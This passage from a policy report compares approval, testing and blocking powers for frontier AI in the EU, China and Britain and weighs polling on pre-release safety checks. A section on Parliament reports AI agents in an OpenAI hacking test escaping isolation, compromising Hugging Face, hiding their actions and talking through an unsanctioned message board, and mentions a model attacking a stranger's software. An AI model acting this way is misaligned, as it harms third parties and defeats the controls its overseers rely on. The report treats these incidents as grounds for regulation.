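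The European Union's *EU AI Act* gives officials a power to block, and leaves them with much of the burden of proof. They can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if their evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so uncertain test results alone might not be enough. The wording on withdrawal is looser and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", so a court may have to decide how much evidence is needed. The AI Office can also avoid a long dispute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers to fix a problem during talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

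CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. That seems right as far as getting developers to explain their reasoning. The chapter's effect on what they release depends on how closely the AI Office reads their reports and whether it will challenge a large company after a launch.

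### What China approves

Of the four, only China requires approval in practice. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in effect covers any chatbot for the general public. The developer applies to its provincial internet regulator, which reviews the file and may test the service before passing the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August 2023, once it had clearance. By the end of 2024, the administration had registered 302 services.

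In form, this system is what advocates of proof before release ask for. The difference lies in what the developer has to prove.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first group includes inciting the overthrow of the state and damaging the country's image, along with terrorism, violence and pornography.

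Developers have to show that their training data and their model's answers meet minimum standards for acceptable content. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The developer asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also tests when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, which prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids all sensitive topics.

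These pass marks make sense for offensive or politically forbidden content, where one bad answer does limited damage. They would be far too low for catastrophic risk, because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would, by the 3/n rule, be compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which is 300 times the 1 in 100,000 in the example.

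China's 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these risks. A nonbinding national framework on AI safety from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons in more depth. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but adds no safety standard for frontier models.

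The company could therefore win approval in China for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, as long as its answers on the listed subjects were acceptable. A harmless model that spoke freely about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would be rejected. Because the measures apply to services for the public, the company could also build the potentially dangerous model and use it internally without registering anything.

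## How has the British position changed?

Britain's AISI is one of the most capable government testers of frontier models, but no law requires developers to let it test anything. The company with the doubtful model from the first section could launch it in Britain without showing it to AISI, or launch it even after AISI had tested it and reported alarming results. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models but had passed no such law by early December 2026. That autumn two parliamentary committees called for legislation, and the prime minister began to describe the danger in much stronger terms.

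### Testing by agreement

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI in November 2023, when it hosted the Bletchley summit. Sunak had argued that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but also that governments could hardly write sensible laws about something they did not yet understand. A public body of expert testers could check the companies' work and help the government learn what a law should cover. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes AISI's main job as testing new types of models before and after release.

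AISI can ask a developer for a model, tell the developer what it finds and publish its research, but it cannot demand the model, order changes or delay the launch. The institute also said early on that it would not designate any system as safe. This was sensible, given how little a passed test proves, but it leaves Britain without any official whose job is to accept or reject a developer's evidence.

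Members of Parliament soon doubted that agreements were enough. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was worried by suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, which was supposed to be a major part of AISI's work. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* urged the next government to name any such companies and report their reasons. Publicity was about the only penalty available, because companies had at most promised to give AISI access.

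Access has improved since then. Anthropic let AISI help test Fable 5 before its launch, and later let it examine a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, even though AISI had caught an earlier Mythos model attacking a stranger's software project. So cooperation can continue after a bad finding, at least with Anthropic. But agreements are least useful with a developer that expects its model to fail, because it has the most reason to refuse testing.

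### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out plans for legislation, but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The law would have required testing and given the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a legal right to see models.

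The idea had support in the House of Lords, where the communications committee had called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models. In a debate on the committee's report, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a speaker for the committee stressed proportionality, wanted to protect open-source developers and small companies, and mentioned that California's attempt to legislate had worried businesses of all sizes.

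In June 2025 ministers delayed the bill by at least a year, saying they wanted a more comprehensive one. The parliamentary session ended in 2026 without it. By October 2026, Rough reports, the government had not introduced the kind of legislation it had promised. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it a power to make AI safety regulations, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

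In the meantime ministers defended a different approach, which was to regulate how AI is used. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the Lords, said that AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Christina Montgomery of IBM had made much the same case to the US Senate in 2023.

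Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has co-written a book chapter on British AI regulation, accepts that regulating AI by sector works well for some problems. A medical regulator, for example, can judge whether a diagnostic tool is reliable enough for hospitals. But no sector regulator supervises someone trying to make a pathogen at home, and if a model used in a dozen industries had a flaw, each industry's regulator would have to deal with it separately. Ritchie, who complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI, therefore wants compulsory testing before release in addition to the existing rules.

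Some peers were also growing impatient with the government. In a Lords debate on June 4, one quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Parliament after the attack on Hugging Face

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Parliament had a specific failure to ask about. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. It acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Rough adds that the agents took steps to conceal their actions.

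On September 4 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes agents that escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models thoroughly enough before deployment. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering legal requirements.

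These were reasonable questions, but an attack during an internal test is better evidence for rules on containment and reporting than for a requirement to prove safety before release. Compulsory testing by AISI would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since AISI had lost control of one of its own exercises that same month. But the incident showed that a leading developer could misjudge its own precautions.

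The government announced that it would set up an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Computer Weekly compared to first responders for cyberattacks. Such a team could limit the damage from the next escape, but it would have no role in deciding whether a model was ready for public release.

Ten days after Onwurah's letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that the law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems. Large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their products, and those businesses are often smaller and less able to find a fault. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including one to place a duty of due diligence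 on developers themselves.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights discusses testing before sale in its chapter on the problems with existing protections, under the heading "Pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators". But the harms that most concern it are discrimination, loss of privacy and the lack of a remedy for people whom AI has harmed. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause.

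A regulator could test for some of these harms before sale more easily than for catastrophic ones. For instance, it could test the software that flags workers against thousands of past cases and compare error rates between groups, since errors would be common enough to count. A general-purpose model could pass every such test and still help an attacker cause mass deaths, so a law built on the committee's concerns would need separate provisions for models whose safety is in doubt.

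The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed on November 14, and three days later no response had appeared.

### What *Guardrails for growth* calls for

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more directly at frontier models. On October 13 it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI and senior officials. It opened a long-term inquiry the next day. Its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

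The first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on November 18. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat, so the report carries some weight with the governing party, though it does not bind ministers.

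The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. The last of these matters most in the example of the doubtful model, because the company would settle the disagreement in its own favor.

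Several of the gaps correspond to kinds of rule that this report has kept apart:

| What the committee finds missing | Kind of rule that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Legal powers to get access to models | Testing rule |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Testing rule, or an audit like the one in Illinois |
| Evidence of safety before release | Approval rule if an authority must accept the evidence; otherwise closer to the EU's model report |
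| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Power to block |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Disclosure rule |

The committee calls the third gap the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Filling it would put at least part of the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show something about the model itself and not only about their own conduct. Combined with a power to halt deployment over weak evidence alone, this requirement could work much like an approval rule, even if no official had to sign off on a release.

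The first item on the committee's list is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. It wants the government, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. California's law and the European code of practice leave companies to set such limits. The committee's proposal would also suit AISI, which could keep reporting its test results without having to declare a model safe. A minister would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and would have to answer for that decision.

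Another gap is the "irreversible release" of open-weight models, for which a power to halt deployment would come too late. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models. Britain could require evidence from developers within its reach, but it could not stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing a model that British users would download.

The committee would also extend controls to the training, containment and internal use of models before release, which would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It thinks that, beyond filling the ten gaps, Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

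The members present all this as good for business. They cite OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's annual output, and argue that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The argument is plausible, but the estimates measure only what AI might contribute to productivity, not how much of that depends on safety rules or how much a delayed release would cost.

### Why ministers have waited

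Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave Narayan, already the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. The government's language grew firmer, though its commitments stayed vague. In a letter to Byrne on September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even which risks they should address.

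Narayan gave the fullest defense of this position in a speech at Imperial College London on October 12. He said that Parliament's early nineteenth-century laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That changed in 1833, when the first four factory inspectors were appointed. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) draws the lesson that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and cites AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, as one such institution.

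The history supports only half of his case. The inspectors of 1833 were few, but they had a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has no comparable right, although it has far more expertise. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make legislation necessary.

His other reason was that Britain cannot solve the problem alone, because capable models spread openly across borders. The committee concedes that American and Chinese firms build most of the most advanced models. Britain also lacks the market power that lets the EU impose rules on foreign companies. These limits are a serious objection to a British ban on open-weight models, but a weaker one to compulsory testing of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have British customers and already work with AISI.

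The government seems to have partly accepted this. In mid-October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Compulsory access would remove AISI's main legal weakness, but it would not by itself require a company to prove that its AI is safe. A month later, the business committee still listed legal access to models among the gaps.

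### Burnham's principles and the G20

On November 30 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing the high uncertainty. He added that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

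The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also concluded that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This strengthens the case for demanding evidence before release, but it also means that a strict approval rule might stop the next generation of models altogether.

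Burnham did not propose such a rule. He put forward four principles:

- People must keep control of AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps based inside the labs, must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI should serve the public good, which includes keeping powerful models in the hands of "good actors".

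Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed his committee's report. They do on transparency and outside checks, but they omit the committee's requests for evidence of safety before release and a power to halt deployment. The first principle implies that someone can intervene, but does not specify who, at what stage or on what evidence. The fourth is hard to reconcile with open-weight release, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot choose who uses them.

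The principles are meant for other governments as much as for Britain. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, and Burnham wants the group of major economies to reach an agreement on AI that year. He called the principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", borrowing President Trump's word. He also said people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. AISI is to help shape the technical standards. Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its presidency.

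The G20 works by consensus. Its members include the United States, whose officials have ruled out an "FDA for AI", and China, whose approval system mainly checks content. An agreement on reporting incidents or sharing test methods looks much more achievable than one requiring proof of safety. But Britain could give AISI legal access to models, or let ministers halt a release, without the G20's agreement. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027.

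## What does the public want, and how firm is its support?

Polls in the United States, Britain and seven other countries have found that most people want some check on powerful AI systems before companies release them, including most supporters of both main American parties. Support depends heavily on the question. It usually ranges from just over half to almost nine in ten, but a poll on a California safety bill, paid for by a business lobby, found more people against the bill than for it. None of the polls below covered what should happen when tests leave a model's safety in doubt, which is where the five kinds of rule differ most.

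### What pollsters have asked

In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 87% of British adults said they would back a law requiring AI developers to prove that their systems are safe before release (Perrigo, 2025, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*). The campaign group ControlAI paid for the poll. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 82% of the same respondents supported compulsory testing by AISI, 71% a licensing regime and 60% a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Licensing had oddly less support than proof, given that governments often use licenses to make companies prove something, and the reason may be that people like the idea of proof more than the bureaucracy it would need.

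Groups with very different politics have sponsored American polls on AI. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, published *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*. The Future of Life Institute released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) in the same week that it called for a ban on superintelligence.

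The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, has polled on the subject repeatedly. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a poll the institute ran for the news site in January 2025, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a longer one from June 2026. Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Two public institutions have also asked about testing: the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023).

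| Fieldwork | Country | Sample | Sponsor | Proposal | Support | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Nine countries | 1,090 to 1,164 adults in each | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe | 59% (Japan) to 76% (Britain, Singapore) | Testing rule |
| January 2025 | Britain | 2,344 adults | ControlAI | Developers must prove systems safe before release | 87% | Approval rule, if an authority judges the proof |
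| January 2025 | US | 1,228 people | AI Policy Institute, for Transformer | Safety standards plus approval by a government board | 73% (7% for no regulation) | Approval rule |
| July–August 2025 | US | 1,202 adults | Program for Public Consultation | Decision-making programs must pass a government test before use | 79% | Approval rule, but not for frontier models |
| September 2025 | US | 1,700 registered voters | Demand Progress | Companies should prove systems safe before releasing anything to the public | 79% | Approval rule, if an authority judges the proof |
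| September–October 2025 | US | 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% | Conditional prohibition or permanent ban |
| May 2026 | US | 1,000 people | Institute for Family Studies | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% (4% opposed) | Testing or approval rule |
| June 2026 | US | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | Government review before release, required instead of voluntary | 65% (22% for voluntary) | Testing rule |
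| June 2026 | US | 1,690 adults | Verasight | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | Testing rule |
| June 2026 | US | The same | Verasight | Federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% | Power to block |

The last column is partly guesswork, because few of the questions specify who would judge the evidence or what would happen after a bad result. The AI Policy Institute's January 2025 question has the clearest approval rule, under which a government board would have to certify that a company had properly accounted for extreme risks. But that option also included safety and security standards, and the alternative was no regulation of developers at all. People who wanted standards without a board had to pick one of the two or answer "not sure", so the 73% who chose the option with the board may overstate support for the board itself.

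The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only the second group wants a prohibition that proof of safety would lift.

Sixty-four percent of the same respondents also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. They rated each approach separately, so they could support conflicting ones. Pollster Bryson Gillette's presentation of the results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), ranks regulation "like pharmaceuticals" and regulation "like software" above the pause. About 73% supported the first and, given its rank, at least 64% must have supported the second. More than a third must therefore have supported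 both, even though drugs need approval before sale and most software does not.

Verasight's figures are the highest partly because respondents had no neutral option. The four answers on safety reviews ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", so people without an opinion had to choose support or opposition. The question about blocking a release also specified a system "found to pose a risk". Most people would presumably stop such a system, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would want for a model whose safety is in doubt.

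Respondents may not have had catastrophes in mind. The Institute for Family Studies asked about 11 kinds of harm, including harm to mental health, the elderly and privacy, and found that majorities supported evaluating AI systems for each one. Support was 87% for evaluating effects on children and families and 88% for national security. A legislator could cite these figures to support a rule on biological weapons, but many respondents might care more about chatbots that harm teenagers.

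People can be optimistic about AI and still want it tested. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, more people told the British government's pollster that AI's benefits outweigh its risks than said the opposite. Yet Singapore tied with Britain for the highest support for independent testing, and Italy had the highest support, at 65%, for having a government-backed safety institute evaluate powerful AI.

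### Has support grown?

The apparent rise in the American figures, from 73% and 79% in 2025 to 82% and 89% in 2026, is not evidence of a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. Only repeated questions can measure change, and few of those are about the release of AI.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked in both 2024 and 2025 whether certain AI programs should have to pass a test before use. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 81% of registered voters favored the requirement. In 2025, 79% of all adults did. Republican support rose from 76% to 84% and Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%, leaving Republicans more supportive than Democrats.

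The most likely reason is that a Democrat was president during the first survey and a Republican during the second. People may trust a government test more when their own party would run it. The Institute for Family Studies found a similar pattern in May 2026. When its question mentioned the White House, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported vetting. The gap disappeared in a related question that did not mention the White House. These shifts are small compared with the overall majority, but they suggest that part of the support depends on who is in office.

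The AI Policy Institute has twice asked Americans to choose between no regulation and a ban on more powerful AI. In January 2025, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. In June 2026, those shares were 63% and 17%. The change looks real because it is too large for sampling error alone, although the second sample consisted of likely voters. Almost all of the increase seems to have come from the undecided, whose share fell from 34% to 20%. Over the same period, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 56%.

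The institute's figure for support of mandatory standards over no regulation also rose, from 73% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, but the two results are not comparable because only the 2025 option required approval by a government board.

Other repeated questions measure general demand for regulation. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists a September 2024 YouGov poll in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In that poll, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. In Britain, the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022, before ChatGPT, to 72% in a later survey, according to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI*. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran both surveys. NatCen, a British research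 organization, found that concern had also grown about five of six uses of AI, with the largest rise, from 44% to 59%, for assessing welfare claims.

ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% of the public thought policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. In January 2025, 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Because the two questions were worded differently, we can't tell from the matching figures whether opinion changed.

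### Choosing between two policies

People can easily support a proposal when a survey offers no alternative. The AI Policy Institute therefore built much of its June 2026 survey around forced choices, in which people read short descriptions of two policies and picked one or answered "not sure".

| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails against extreme risks | 78% | No regulation of developers | 8% |
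| Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | 63% | No regulation of developers | 17% |
| Mandatory guardrails against extreme risks | 66% | The same ban | 21% |
| Required government review before release | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Formal government review before wide release | 68% | Company testing, with the government acting mainly after problems occur | 20% |
| Standards set and checked by government | 62% | Standards set and checked by companies | 24% |

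Support for the conditional ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. The institute interprets the higher figure more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. A campaigner who quotes only the 63% is therefore misrepresenting what voters want. Mandatory guardrails are popular, but the description of them doesn't mention approval before release, so companies would have to take precautions but might still release a model of doubtful safety.

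In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". This is also a conditional ban, but it drew almost four times as much support as the other ban did when respondents could choose guardrails instead. The answers can be consistent, because someone might allow the next model but not a superhuman one. The format probably also raised support, because people tend to agree with a statement that comes with no competing policy or stated drawback.

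The question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) only partly supports the survey report's claim that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. Questions that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal included objections, such as red tape and slower innovation, and three of the forced-choice questions began with a sentence for each side. But the choice between required and voluntary review, and the three choices involving guardrails, a ban or no regulation, included no argument against any option. These four questions measure which policy people prefer, but not whether they would still prefer it after hearing objections.

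The institute also compared eight ways of asking about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. In a wording experiment, a pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so that only the wording can explain a difference. The report mentions split samples, but the published results give no separate group sizes for these eight questions, so everyone may have answered all eight. If so, some people may have repeated earlier answers to be consistent, which would narrow the range.

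Surprisingly, the lowest support, 59%, was for the mildest of the eight arrangements, tests that the government already ran with the companies' cooperation. A formal review before release had 65%, and a bill requiring safety tests had 71%. If respondents had been weighing how much power each proposal gave the government, the order should have been closer to the reverse. They were probably reacting to particular words. The 59% question included the objection that testing could give the government "too much influence over private technology companies". Democrats supported the tests less than Republicans did, by 56% to 65%, and may not have wanted to give this administration more influence.

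### Who should judge the evidence?

The public is much less sure who should accept or reject a developer's proof of safety than it is that a check is needed. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company and 35% were not sure. The survey took place in mid-June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline on the government's orders. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether that model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

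Few people want companies to judge themselves. In the British poll, 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most often wanted international scientific organizations or national regulators to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies ranked fourth overall, but first among the people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do.

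### The Maryland survey

Most respondents to an ordinary poll have never thought about the proposal they are asked about, so the University of Maryland's program first has its respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal. They rate how convincing each argument is before giving their own view. Experts from both sides of the debate review the material to check that the briefing is accurate and the arguments are the strongest available.

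In 2025, majorities of 59% to 69% found arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, such as the claims that too much caution would hurt innovation and that private companies can deal with risks faster than the government. Larger majorities, 77% to 84%, found the arguments in favor convincing. After reading both sides, 79% still wanted the programs to pass a government test before use. This is the best evidence that people have thought about their support, because many of them had just accepted that the requirement could do some harm.

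The test described in the 2024 survey would apply to programs that make important decisions about people in health care, banking, hiring, criminal justice and welfare, not to frontier models as such. It would look for violations of regulations, bias and security flaws. The survey compared this to how the FDA regulates drugs, and the comparison works fairly well for these programs, since an official can run thousands of past loan applications through one and count the mistakes. Respondents did not have to consider a danger that nobody knows how to measure, or a test that might never give a clear answer.

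The 2024 survey did include one question about large-scale AI projects. After reading arguments on both sides, 77% of respondents favored an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set standards for these projects and inspect whether developers complied. This suggests that support for oversight of the largest systems also holds after people read objections, but the question did not give the agency power to approve or stop a release.

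The method has weaknesses too. The 2025 respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and only 7.9% of those invited took part. Reading two balanced lists of arguments on a screen is much calmer than a political campaign, in which one side may have far more money to promote its arguments.

### One bill, four questions

California's SB 1047 came closer to a real campaign. Between May and September 2024, pollsters working for the bill's supporters and opponents surveyed the state's likely voters. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support, while Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found 28%. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, sponsored the first poll, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, sponsored the second. The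 AI Policy Institute also ran several polls, including its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024).

| Interviews | Pollster | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research, for a co-sponsor | Companies must test powerful AI and add reasonable safeguards against catastrophe; no objections | 77% | Not reported |
| July | AI Policy Institute | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
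| August 9–12 | Rosenblatt, for the Chamber of Commerce | A new agency, fines for small startups and companies leaving the state; no safety benefits | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute, with an opponent of the bill | Safety protocols, audits and lawsuits by the state, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The results of the Binder and Chamber polls are 49 points apart, though each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points. The bill's text changed over the summer, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

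The Chamber's respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would make small startups pay "potentially" tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The question did not mention safety. The part about small startups was wrong, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which rules out most of them. The mention of a new agency had some basis in fact, because the bill still provided for the Frontier Model Division when the interviews ended. Wiener dropped it three days later.

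Wiener called the question the most manipulative he had ever seen and accused the Chamber of describing "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill's text on penalties. The Binder question was hardly neutral either, since it described the dangers, called the safeguards "reasonable" and gave no reason to object. Another co-sponsor paid for the survey reported in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). That survey asked voters across the country whether Newsom should sign the bill.

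The September poll is the most useful of these, because people who disagreed about the bill wrote it together. The AI Policy Institute's director worked on *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. Their description of the bill drew more support than opposition, by 37 points. They then asked which side's arguments people agreed with more, and the supporters' lead fell to 26 points. In a third question, they named well-known people and groups on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, and the lead fell to 15 points (48% to 33%).

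The three questions measure slightly different things, so the decline doesn't show exactly how much support was lost. But it is probably a better guide to what happens in a political fight than the first answer, because some people change sides or become unsure when they learn that politicians they like oppose a proposal. Supporters kept a lead in every version that presented both sides.

### What a sponsored poll is good for

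A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their order and which results to publicize. The American Prospect found that the Chamber's result appeared in a Politico newsletter before the Chamber published the full question. The AI Policy Institute openly describes itself as an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion". Public Citizen opens its list of polls by warning lawmakers that siding with the AI industry puts them at odds with voters, so the group probably didn't look hard for contrary results.

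These polls are still good evidence of the direction of opinion. Progressive and conservative groups, a university, a polling company and the British government all found majorities for checking AI before release, and they had different reasons for asking. The wording of the questions is more of a worry than the sampling. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat a set of its questions word for word, and reports that the results were close. This tested the sampling but could not show whether the questions were slanted.

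The exact percentages deserve much less trust. In their research overview *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. For example, in an early AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Americans preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a question with a middle answer, on which 30% said the pace was fine, 19% were unsure and 2.5% thought it too slow, leaving about half who thought it too fast.

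### Slower progress and China

Most Americans favor AI safety rules even if AI develops more slowly as a result, according to a survey published in September 2025 by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. In the survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

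Demand Progress found that a smaller majority that same month, 57%, wanted more government oversight of AI companies "even if it means slower AI progress", although 79% of the same respondents wanted proof of safety before release. Support may have been higher in Gallup's poll because it asked about keeping rules, while Demand Progress asked about adding oversight, and people are often reluctant to change what they believe is already in place. But there were hardly any federal safety rules for frontier models in 2025, so the Demand Progress question was closer to the choice Congress faced.

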